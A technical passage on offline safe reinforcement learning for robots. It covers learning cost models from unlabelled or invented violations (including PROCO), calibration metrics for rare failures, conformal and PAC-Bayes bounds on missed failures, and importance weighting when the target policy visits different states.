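The model did best on the three tasks with the largest gap between the two groups. Six tasks are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that the model learns more when the groups differ more clearly.

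Wrong labels reduce this contrast. In the circling task, Burnwal and colleagues replaced 20% of the non-preferred trajectories with ones from the unlabelled set, which would shrink the average gap from 118 to about 94. The method still beat all its competitors, though its performance declined as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 50%. Some robustness is expected because the unlabelled set also contains high-cost trajectories, so many of the comparisons are wrong even with perfect labels.

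It is harder to deal with kinds of failure that are missing from the data. Performance in the circling task fell as the number of non-preferred trajectories dropped from 50 to 5, and Burnwal and colleagues warn that the policy may not learn to avoid behaviour that the examples leave out. For the walking robot, a cost model trained on 50 forward falls might learn very little about backward ones. In another experiment, the non-preferred trajectories had low reward as well as high cost, and none of the methods learned a safe policy.

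*SafeMIL* (2025) uses a similar idea with groups of trajectories. It trains a cost function to score a non-preferred group above an unlabelled one, then imitates the trajectories with a low predicted cost.

### Inventing violations

When the log contains no violations, there is nothing to redistribute or compare. PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, gets the missing information from a written description of the constraint. It is meant for logs in which interventions averted collisions, so the final states look safe.

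PROCO has four stages:

1. A language model turns the description into a short program that labels each state safe or unsafe. The instructions ask it to be "a little more conservative" and to include states that are close to a violation.
2. The researchers check the program on up to 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it must flag, and on the safe log, where it must flag between 10% and 30% of the samples. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.
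3. Seven dynamics models learn from the log, and PROCO keeps the best five. It starts from logged states, adds noise to the policy's actions and simulates one step. If the program flags the next state predicted by any of the five models, the step counts as a violation. PROCO keeps the rollouts with violations and discards the rest.
4. The reachability recursion, here with positive values for danger, runs on the relabelled log and the invented violations. It estimates which states make a failure unavoidable, and the policy learns to avoid them.

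The check in the second stage changes the program considerably. In one task, a robot is unsafe within 0.3 metres of a hazard or when it touches a pillar. The first program used thresholds of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and flagged only 2% of the safe samples. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and flagged 40%. The language model's final program used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

In a walking task with a speed limit of 2.34, a 5% safety margin still missed two of the 100 unsafe samples. The log records the speed at the end of each step, but the robot can exceed the limit during a step and slow down before the step ends. The final program used a 15% margin.

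### How much safer the policies became

The researchers tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, 12 involving navigation and five with speed limits. They removed all unsafe data from existing logs and kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost program. Each result is an average over three random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. They scaled costs by 10 and counted a task as safe if the scaled cost was at most 1, which seems to allow ten unsafe steps per episode.

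They added PROCO to three existing algorithms that learn safe policies from logs:

| Algorithm | Average cost, without → with PROCO | Safe tasks out of 17 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

Violations fell sharply, but so did rewards. FISOR combined with PROCO earned a reward of 0.1 or less on nine of the 17 tasks, on a scale set by the lowest and highest rewards in the log. A robot can avoid hazards by barely moving, so part of the improvement may come from policies that hardly attempt the task. Two of the robots with speed limits did better, keeping a reward of about 0.5 with no violations.

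A theorem in the same work shows that adding PROCO can't make a state that was classified as dangerous look safe. The theorem covers estimates for logged states, and a policy can still behave badly elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the resulting policy can't be less safe than before, but in their own Walker2d results, adding PROCO raised LSPC's cost from 0 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83.

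The researchers also removed parts of the FISOR version one at a time:

| Version | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No noise in the rollouts | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Logged states not relabelled | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| No dynamics model | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| No checking of the cost program | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| No request for a strict cost program | 1.51 | 0.17 |

The version without a dynamics model only relabels the log with the strict program and adds no simulated violations. Relabelling alone reduced FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, and adding rollouts halved the remaining cost. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require simulation, although rollouts without relabelling worked about as well. Someone with a good written rule and a poor dynamics model could start with relabelling.

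PROCO's advantage also depends on how many violations the log contains. When the researchers put back a random 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was still about 7, compared with about 0.75 with PROCO. When they put back all of it, PROCO reduced violations but also reduced reward. PROCO's cost rose moderately as they added unsafe data, probably because the policy partly imitates the log and so copies some unsafe actions.

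### Can a model simulate a failure it was never shown?

A dynamics model trained only on safe steps has no examples of crashes, but PROCO mostly doesn't need it to simulate one. The model only has to predict that the robot gets closer to danger, because the strict cost program marks the violation before contact. Since that program also flags 10% to 30% of the safe log, many of the simulated "violations" resemble states in the training data.

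The cart from the earlier sections is half a metre from a wall, moving towards it at 2 metres per second, and needs 1 metre to stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the cart hits the wall during the third step even with full braking. A one-step rollout does not violate the true constraint. Under a strict rule that flags any cart within 0.4 metres of the wall, the same rollout counts as a violation because it ends 0.31 metres away. But the strict rule also flags a cart moving at 0.2 metres per second, 0.35 metres from the wall, although it could stop within a centimetre.

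PROCO's analysis explains why short distances to a violation help. Score safe states −1 and unsafe states 1, and suppose that a violation is certain after $t$ steps. If $\delta$ measures the error of the dynamics model per step, the estimated danger is at least

$$-(1-\gamma^t) + \gamma^t(1 - 2t\delta)$$

A positive value means that the method classifies the state as one that leads to failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.78 for $t = 1$ and −0.05 for $t = 5$, so at five steps the bound no longer guarantees detection.

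Experiments with longer rollouts support the same conclusion. Average cost rose from 0.60 with one simulated step to 0.87 with two and 4.41 with five. Almost all of the increase with five steps came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. In one button-pressing task, five-step rollouts raised the cost from 1.15 to 10.36. On the five tasks with speed limits, the average cost rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.18.

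The argument still depends on $\delta$ being small close to a violation, and a log without violations has the least data there. Extrapolation is fairly safe for a cart that keeps rolling at nearly the same speed, but much less safe for a walking robot whose leg gives way beyond a certain lean. If an operator caught the robot every time, the log contains no falls from that lean, and the dynamics model may predict a recovery. A strict rule on torso height could still flag the lean, but the warning would come from the rule, not the simulation. If a foot slips while the torso is at normal height, the rule doesn't help either.

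The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers made the safe-only logs by deleting violations from logs that had many, and deliberately kept states with different levels of danger. A robot run by a cautious operator might rarely get close to the boundary. The 100 unsafe samples, which a log with no failures wouldn't supply, also helped. Even a program that flags all 100 could miss up to 3% of similar violations, by the 3/n rule.

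The cost program can use only what the robot observes. It couldn't detect an overheated pan without a temperature reading, and the researchers say that PROCO doesn't yet work with camera images. They also found that PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when a FISOR model trained on many unsafe samples classified it as dangerous. They call this high precision, but it is a low miss rate, which is easier to achieve with a strict rule that also flags many safe states.

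### Why invented violations have no base rate

PROCO's violations can show roughly where danger begins, but the programmer's choices determine how many there are. The method keeps only rollouts that contain a violation, adds noise to the actions, and accepts a violation if any of five models predicts it. If each model independently wrongly predicted a violation on 10% of safe steps, the method would count 41% of safe steps as violations.

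Strict labels have the same problem. A program that flags 10% to 30% of safe steps would flag between 95,000 and 285,000 of them in the walking robot's log, which has 200 falls. A simulator that used these labels as hazards would predict a fall in practically every episode.

Adding a few invented falls to the real ones doesn't solve this. With 1,000 extra falls, the overall odds of a fall in the training data are six times too high. As with SMOTE, subtracting a constant can't fully correct this, because the invented falls cluster where the rollouts happened to produce them.

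Estimating a policy's failure rate requires knowing how often it reaches the boundary and how often it fails once there, and invented violations provide neither. Two policies with the same boundary can have very different failure rates, because one may cross it in half of its episodes and the other in one out of 100. The boundary can still provide an upper limit. If every real failure passes through a flagged state and 30% of a policy's episodes enter one, at most 30% of its episodes fail. But with a rule as strict as PROCO's, almost every episode may enter a flagged state, which would put the limit close to 100%.

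Real labels on randomly chosen episodes do provide a base rate. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) combines them with comparisons like those in OSIL. A labeller judges which of two segments is safer, and separately marks a random sample of whole trajectories as safe or unsafe for calibration. If someone labelled 200 of the robot's 2,000 episodes, chosen at random, they would find about 20 falls and could estimate the behaviour policy's fall rate as 10%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. Labelling the 200 most worrying episodes instead would find more falls, but the fall rate among them couldn't be applied to the rest of the log.

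## Testing and correcting predicted violation probabilities

A random sample of episodes can also show whether a predictor's probabilities are right, as long as the sample is never used in training. If we set aside 400 of the robot's 2,000 episodes, the sample will contain, on average, 190,000 steps, 50 deep wobbles and 40 falls. The usual measures of calibration average over all 190,000 steps, so errors at the 50 dangerous steps, the deep wobbles, barely affect the result.

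### Calibration scores when failures are rare

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each bin's average prediction against the share of its steps on which a failure happened. For a calibrated predictor, the points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

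Here bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ steps, with an average prediction of $\bar{p}_b$ and a failure rate of $\bar{y}_b$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, and log loss is the cross-entropy divided by the number of steps.

The table compares four predictors on the held-out episodes. As before, the robot falls in 80% of deep wobbles and nowhere else.

| Prediction | ECE | Largest gap in a bin | Brier score | Log loss |
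|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | 0.00021 | 0.00021 | 0.00021 | infinite |
| 0.00021 at every step | 0 | 0 | 0.00021 | 0.0020 |
| 0.4 at deep wobbles, 0.0001 elsewhere | 0.00021 | 0.4 | 0.00008 | 0.0003 |
| 0.8 at deep wobbles, zero elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 |

The second predictor is almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives a deep wobble the same risk as standing still. Its ECE is still lower than that of the third predictor, which finds every dangerous step but predicts only half the true risk there. The third has the same ECE as a predictor that says the robot never falls. *TCE* (2023) reports a real case involving a severely imbalanced dataset. Several ECE values for five learning algorithms were small, but a measure built on statistical tests indicated that none of the models was well calibrated.

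Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, does reveal the third predictor's error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) suggests that it may be useful in safety applications, but warns that it is noisy when bins contain few cases. For example, if a bin holds three steps, each with a 30% true risk of a fall, there is a 34% chance that none of them ends in a fall, and even a perfect predictor then has a gap of 0.3.

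True probabilities give the best Brier score and log loss on average, so these two measures put the fourth predictor first, but the differences are tiny. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that sporadic events have little effect on the Brier score, which can lead people to prefer naive systems. The Brier skill score, which *Metrics reloaded* (2022) describes as the Brier score normalised by that of a naive system, makes the differences visible. Measured as the improvement over predicting the base rate, it is 0% for the second predictor, 60% for the third and 80% for the fourth. The fourth predictor can't reach 100% even though its probabilities are correct, because they don't show which wobbles will end in a fall.

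### Measures for the dangerous steps

A more direct check looks only at steps with a high predicted risk. Choose a limit before looking at the outcomes, say 10%, add up the predictions above it and count the falls. The third predictor expects 20 falls at the 50 deep wobbles, and there are 40. If its probabilities were right, the count would vary with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum p\,(1-p)} = \sqrt{50 \times 0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 3.5$$

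so the result is almost six standard deviations too high. The total over all steps wouldn't reveal this, because the predictor expects another 20 falls among the ordinary strides. For a predictor that never goes above the limit, the 50 or 100 highest predictions can serve instead.

Recall should be compared at a fixed false alarm rate, because any method can raise recall by sounding more alarms. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) gives dangerous failures extra weight in training, and its adaptive version adds more weight when obstacles are close or the sensors are noisy. The adaptive weights raised recall for near misses from 98.5% to 99.8%, but they also raised false alarms from 33% of safe cases to 50%. Ferzana then used separate episodes to set each method's threshold so that both gave about 33% false alarms. Recall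 was then 98.6% with adaptive weights and 98.4% without, so nearly all of the original gain came from sounding more alarms.

The rate can be measured per step or per episode, and operators usually care about the per-episode rate. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder et al., 2022) counts a false alarm if the predictor raises an alarm at any point in a successful run, and a miss only if it raises none before a failure. Per-step errors accumulate over an episode, as they do with false terminations in a simulator, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would interrupt 39% of 500-step walks.

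A predictor can have good recall and still be poorly calibrated. The third predictor ranks every deep wobble above every ordinary stride, so it matches the correct predictor's recall at any alarm rate.

The predicted fall rate per episode is the sum of the hazards over all recorded steps, divided by the number of episodes. On average this should equal the observed rate, 40 falls in 400 walks. Applying the survival formula to each recorded walk gives too low a rate, because the record of a fallen robot leaves out the risk it would have faced later. With a constant hazard, this method would give a fall rate of 50% for a robot that actually falls in 90% of its walks.

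All of these checks require each episode to stay entirely on one side of the split. *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) instead splits 10,000 recorded transitions by row, using 80% to fit dynamics models, 10% for choices such as when to stop training, and 10% for calibration. Neighbouring moments of one run can then end up in both the fitting and the calibration data. The paper uses the calibration rows to choose between two dynamics models, which may both benefit from the overlap, and to decide whether some of the policy's training mixes real and simulated states. For a predictor of falls, a training step taken just before a test step could reveal the test step's label.

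### How a rebalanced test set inflates precision

Precision, the share of alarms followed by a failure, depends on how common failures are in the test data. Ferzana's main experiment simulated 2,000 navigation episodes and cut them into 294,000 overlapping windows. The task was to predict from ten steps whether a failure would happen in the next 50. The evaluation used 53,088 of these windows, 30,000 normal and 23,088 with a failure.

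Failures made up 7.85% of the original windows, or about 23,080. The sampled data contains 23,088 failures, which matches up to rounding, so the study kept all of them. It kept only about one in nine of the normal windows, which raised the share of failures to 43%.

A predictor with 90% recall that gives false alarms on 5% of normal windows would catch 20,779 failures whether it is run on the evaluation set or on all 294,000 windows. In the evaluation set it would also produce 1,500 false alarms, so its precision would be 93%. Across all the windows it would produce about 13,500 false alarms, which would lower its precision to 61%.

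The same calculation applies to the models that Ferzana tested, if the study dropped normal windows at random:

| Model | Recall | False alarms | Precision in the study | Precision over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, balanced classes | 88% | 14% | 83% | 34% |
| Logistic regression, weighted by severity | 97% | 33% | 69% | 20% |
| Boosted trees, balanced classes | 99.9% | about 1.4% | 98% | about 86% |

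The boosted trees still look good, but two out of three alarms from the first model would be false. In the walking robot's log, one step in 4,750 is a fall, so a model that caught 90% of falls and raised an alarm on 5% of the other steps would raise about 260 false alarms for every fall it caught.

Dropping normal windows at random doesn't affect recall or the false-alarm rate, but it changes precision, reliability diagrams and the Brier score. Counting each remaining normal window nine times in the test restores the original proportions. If normal windows were dropped from the training data in the same way, the predictions also need the odds correction for resampling.

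The failures in this experiment were deviations of more than 3 metres from a straight path and approaches within 0.8 metres of an obstacle. No robot collided with anything. Ferzana ran an additional simulation with a less careful controller, in which 108 of 600 episodes ended in a collision. Those episodes produced 1,341 collision windows, about 12 for each collision, so the reported collision recall of 96.6% is less certain than it would be if each window came from a separate collision.

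### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

If the probabilities turn out to be wrong, it may be possible to correct them without retraining the predictor. Platt scaling takes the predicted log-odds $z$ and fits a logistic regression with $z$ as its only input:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the predictions do not change. The constant $b$ multiplies all the odds by the same factor, which corrects a predictor that is uniformly too high or too low. A slope $a$ above 1 spreads the predictions apart and can correct a predictor whose outputs are too close together. A score that only ranks states, such as the survival score that Jang and colleagues learn, can also go through this step.

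Platt scaling has only two parameters, but a few failures may not be enough to fit them. With $k$ failures, the standard error of $b$ alone is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. The odds are therefore uncertain by about 17% with 40 failures and by more than 50% with five.

The slope is more fragile, because it can depend on a single fall. For the predictor that gives deep wobbles a risk of 0.4, all 40 held-out falls happen at deep wobbles. This is another case of separation, so there is no best finite slope. If one more robot fell during an ordinary stride, the best slope would be 1.5. Fixing the slope at 1 avoids this problem but would leave this predictor unchanged, because its predicted total is already right.

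Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption, that risk never decreases as the score increases. It replaces the scores with the non-decreasing staircase that has the smallest squared error. To find it, sort the steps by score and start with each outcome as its own estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two groups and use their average. For ten steps:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
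|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected probability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Every level above zero must contain at least one failure, so five failures give at most six levels. The steps with the lowest scores get a probability of exactly 0, and those scoring above every safe step get exactly 1, neither of which is believable. Even if 100,000 low-scoring steps contained no fall, the hazard could still be as high as 0.00003 by the 3/n rule, which adds up to a 1.5% chance of a fall in a 500-step walk. Replacing the zeros with a small positive value avoids an infinite log loss when a fall happens at one of those steps.

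Platt scaling is usually safer with 40 failures, and isotonic regression becomes attractive with hundreds. Neither can separate two steps that have the same score, so if the predictor can't detect whether a bottle is full, full and empty bottles get the same corrected risk.

Training, recalibration and the final test each need separate failures, and the robot's log contains only 200. To avoid reserving failures just for recalibration, one can train the predictor five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the training episodes, and fit the correction to the predictions for the episodes left out. The final test still needs episodes used for neither training nor recalibration.

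### What 30 caught failures prove

Suppose a predictor raises the alarm before all 30 failures in a test. With a true miss rate of $m$, the chance of that is $(1-m)^{30}$, so the calculation for a log with no failures gives an upper limit of

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 9.5\%$$

After catching all 30 failures, the predictor could still have a miss rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. A single miss among the 30 would raise that limit to about 15%. If the predictor catches every failure, it takes 59 failures to show that it misses fewer than 5%, and about 300 to show that it misses fewer than 1%. At the walking robot's fall rate, 300 falls would require 3,000 held-out episodes.

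Conformal prediction, a method for turning past errors into guarantees about new cases, seems to do better. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use it to set the alarm threshold of a driver warning system and a grasping robot from the failures alone. Take $n$ recorded failures, note the highest score that the predictor gave before each one, and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest of these scores. The predictor then misses a new failure only if its score is among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$. If the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely, then

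$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

With the threshold at the lowest score among 19 failures, the chance of a miss is at most 1/20, or 5%. With 99 failures it is at most 1%. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the system then gives more false alarms.

For 30 failures, the formula gives a miss probability of 3.2%, while the earlier calculation allowed up to 9.5%. Both are correct. The 3.2% is an average over all the sets of 30 failures the log might have contained. For the one set we have, the threshold's true miss rate is fixed but unknown, and it exceeds $m$ with probability $(1-m)^{30}$. About one such threshold in five has a miss rate above 5%, and one in 20 has a miss rate above 9.5%. Farid and colleagues found the same in a simulated toy problem, where the average miss rate met the target but many individual thresholds didn't.

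Whether an average is enough depends on who uses it. Luo and colleagues point out that a low probability of a missed warning can satisfy a driver who has at most one dangerous moment in a lifetime, but not a company with a large fleet, because the misses may be correlated.

A single failure with a very low score can also make the threshold useless. If 29 of 30 falls had scores above 0.3 and the other had a score of 0.0002, the threshold drops to 0.0002 and the alarm sounds on almost every walk. With 39 failures and a target of 5%, $k$ is 2, so the lowest score no longer sets the threshold.

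The guarantee limits missed failures only if the calibration scores come from failures. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, calibrate their robot monitor on successful runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. On household tasks averaging over 8,500 steps, their best version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, so its miss and false-alarm rates added up to 44 percentage points. They chose the alarm setting that gave the best balanced accuracy in their tests, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

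### A bound that allows training on the same failures

Farid and colleagues wanted a high-confidence guarantee for the one dataset they had, so they used PAC-Bayes theory. It bounds the error of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution by comparing that distribution with one fixed before seeing the data.

They first show why a bound on the total error isn't enough. In their toy problem, a failure happens when the sum of an observed and a hidden number reaches a threshold. If 12.5% of cases fail, no observation makes failure more likely than success, so the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure. It is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure, however much data it has.

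Their class-conditional bound instead covers misses and false alarms separately, or any weighted mixture of the two. For misses alone, with confidence $1-\delta$, it is

$$\text{miss rate} \le \hat{m} + \frac{5}{3}\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\ln(2/\delta)}{Np}} + \frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\hat{m}$ is the miss rate on the $N$ training episodes, $p$ is a cautious estimate of the share of episodes that fail, and KL measures how far training moved the distribution of predictors from its starting point.

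For the walking robot, let $N = 2{,}000$, $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Even if the predictor catches every fall and KL is zero, the PAC-Bayes bound is 65%. If the same predictor had caught 200 held-out falls, the simple test above would give 1.5%. The PAC-Bayes bound is looser because it allows continued training on the data that the guarantee uses, and the gap is large when failures are rare.

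Farid and colleagues say that, for a given confidence level, a fixed number of failures is enough to achieve a bound. In the formula as stated, this holds for the first square root but not for the second, which shrinks as $Np^2$ grows. If the 200 falls came from 20,000 episodes instead of 2,000, the bound would exceed 100% and be uninformative.

Their experiments included more failures. A simulated drone flying between obstacles crashed in 25% of runs, or 51% when some obstacles were hidden behind others, and they trained on 20,000 simulated environments for each setting. The bounds on the total error were 12.8% and 15.4%, close to the measured errors of 10.1% and 12.5%. In 30 flights with a real drone, the predictor caught all 11 failures. With so few failures, that result is still consistent with a miss rate of 24%, so the evidence for the low miss rate comes mainly from simulation.

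### A calibrated alarm for robot policies

A more recent method limits misses and false alarms together. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a small network that monitors a larger one that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. VLA-TuG reads the larger network's internal activity and produces a failure score. It learns from 3,180 episodes, and a language model marked the time of each failure in them. Training uses only the part of a failed episode before that time, so VLA-TuG learns what leads up to a failure.

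The method sets the threshold using a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a minimum share $\beta$ of failures detected in time. It statistically tests a range of thresholds on calibration episodes and keeps those that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If no threshold passes, the method abstains, so the user knows that the monitor can't support the requested rates.

Podolinsky and colleagues ran this 14 times on one benchmark, dividing the data differently each time. VLA-TuG abstained in four to seven runs, depending on the targets. In the remaining runs, both limits held on new episodes of familiar tasks. Two common conformal methods always returned a threshold, but one of them met the false-alarm limit in only 57–71% of runs. On unfamiliar tasks, where the theory gives no guarantee, VLA-TuG's false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of the runs with a threshold, and its detection limit held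 in 57–90%. Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are rough, because there were at most ten such runs for each target.

The two limits also give a minimum precision. If a share $\pi$ of episodes fail, then

$$P(\text{failure given an alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

In the tests, this minimum was between 58% and 71%. For the walking robot, which falls in 10% of its walks, the minimum would be only 31% with a monitor that detects 80% of falls and raises a false alarm in 20% of walks without a fall. A user therefore has to know how often the robot fails in the place where it will work.

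"Calibrated" here describes the alarm threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues say that the score need not be a probability, and their training gives extra weight to the rarer class, which would distort the score as an estimate of probability. A simulator that needs hazards can't use such a score directly.

### Calibrated steps and calibrated episodes

Even correct step probabilities can combine into a wrong probability for the episode. Suppose half of the logged robots carry a heavy load that the predictor can't detect. A loaded robot falls in 20% of its deep wobbles, and an unloaded one never falls. If each walk has up to five deep wobbles, about 8% of all deep wobbles end in a fall, so a predictor that gives each one a hazard of 8% is calibrated.

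For walks like those in the log, the survival formula gives a fall rate of 34%, which is correct. But for a target policy with 20 wobbles per walk, it gives 81%, while the true rate is 49% and can't exceed 50%, because half of the robots never fall. The formula's estimate is too high because it applies the same 8% risk to every wobble, although a robot that has survived ten wobbles is probably unloaded.

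A model can also be calibrated for episodes without showing which steps are dangerous, for example by giving every walk a 10% chance of a fall, so both levels need testing. One test of the whole simulator is to run the behaviour policy in it from the starting states of held-out episodes. The predicted fall rate should be close to the logged one. With 400 episodes and a true rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the simulator predicts 5% for the policy that produced its training data, we have little reason to trust its predictions for other policies.

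Simulated inputs can spoil calibration even when the policy stays the same. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images to predict whether a racing car will stay on the track for the next $k$ frames. Some of their systems forecast future images and pass them to a classifier. Over long horizons, the forecasts drift away from the images the classifier was trained on, and its risk estimates become miscalibrated. Mao and colleagues adapt the classifier without labels by training it to be less uncertain about the forecasts, and report far fewer false positives. They also calibrate the resulting scores, because the classifier can still be wrong when it is certain. Comparing the final probabilities with real outcomes tests the forecasts and the classifier together.

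### When the target policy visits different states

All of the checks and guarantees so far describe the states that the behaviour policy visits. Suppose the log has 1,000 sharp turns, 950 on a dry floor and 50 on a wet one, with ten falls on each. A predictor that can't detect a wet floor gives every sharp turn a hazard of 2%, which is perfectly calibrated on the log. The target policy takes a shortcut through the kitchen, so wet floors make up half of its turns instead of one in 20, ten times as many. Its true hazard per turn is

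$$0.5 \times \frac{10}{950} + 0.5 \times \frac{10}{50} = 10.5\%$$

The prediction is still 2%.

A predictor that took the floor's condition as an input would give 1% for dry turns and 20% for wet ones. These probabilities would remain correct for the target policy, because calibration within each kind of state carries over. But the log contains only 50 wet turns, so the 20% estimate has a standard error of almost six percentage points. That error hardly matters for the behaviour policy, but it affects half of the target policy's turns.

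A policy trained inside the learned model can make this worse, because training may lead it to the states with errors. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang warn that policy optimisation can exploit errors that were rare in the data used to fit the model. The tests in *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) illustrate what a check on logged data can miss. *SAFER* uses labelled data to restrict a robot arm to a range of actions in which at most a chosen share, such as 15%, is unsafe. The observed shares agreed well with these limits when the researchers drew actions from the range at random. A trained policy doesn't choose at random, and it could still prefer the unsafe 15% because the limit applies only to the average over the range.

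Importance weighting corrects for the change of policy by counting each logged step in proportion to how much more often the target policy visits its state:

$$w(s) = \frac{\text{how often the target policy visits } s}{\text{how often the behaviour policy visits } s}$$

A wet turn gets a weight of 10 and a dry turn a weight of $500/950$, or about 0.53. The weighted falls add up to about 105 and the weighted turns to 1,000, which gives the correct fall rate of 10.5%. The same weights can be used to draw a reliability diagram or to fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

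The price is a loss of effective failures. Weighted failures carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

unweighted ones. The 20 falls on sharp turns are now worth 11, because the ten on dry floors barely count. A miss-rate test that would have been weak with 20 failures is weaker still with 11.

These weights also require knowing how often the target policy will turn on a wet floor, which usually means trusting the simulator. Weighting whole episodes avoids this. Each episode's weight is the product of $\pi(a_t|s_t)/\beta(a_t|s_t)$ over all steps, where $\pi$ and $\beta$ are the probabilities that the target and behaviour policies give to the logged action. But the variance of this product can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between a short and a long step with equal probability,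 and the target policy chooses the short step 60% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. Over 50 steps, the average squared weight is 1.04 to the power of 50, or about 7, so 200 weighted failures give an estimate about as precise as 28 unweighted ones would. Over 500 steps, the average squared weight is more than 300 million, and one or two episodes determine the estimate.

A conformal threshold has the same limitation because it relies on the next failure resembling the recorded ones. For example, one policy's falls on wet floors may have much lower scores than the recorded stumbles of another policy on carpet.

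Weighting can't help with states that are missing from the log. Without the 50 wet turns in the log, the hazard on half of the target policy's turns would be unknown, and the policy's overall hazard per turn could be anything from about 0.5% to just over 50%.
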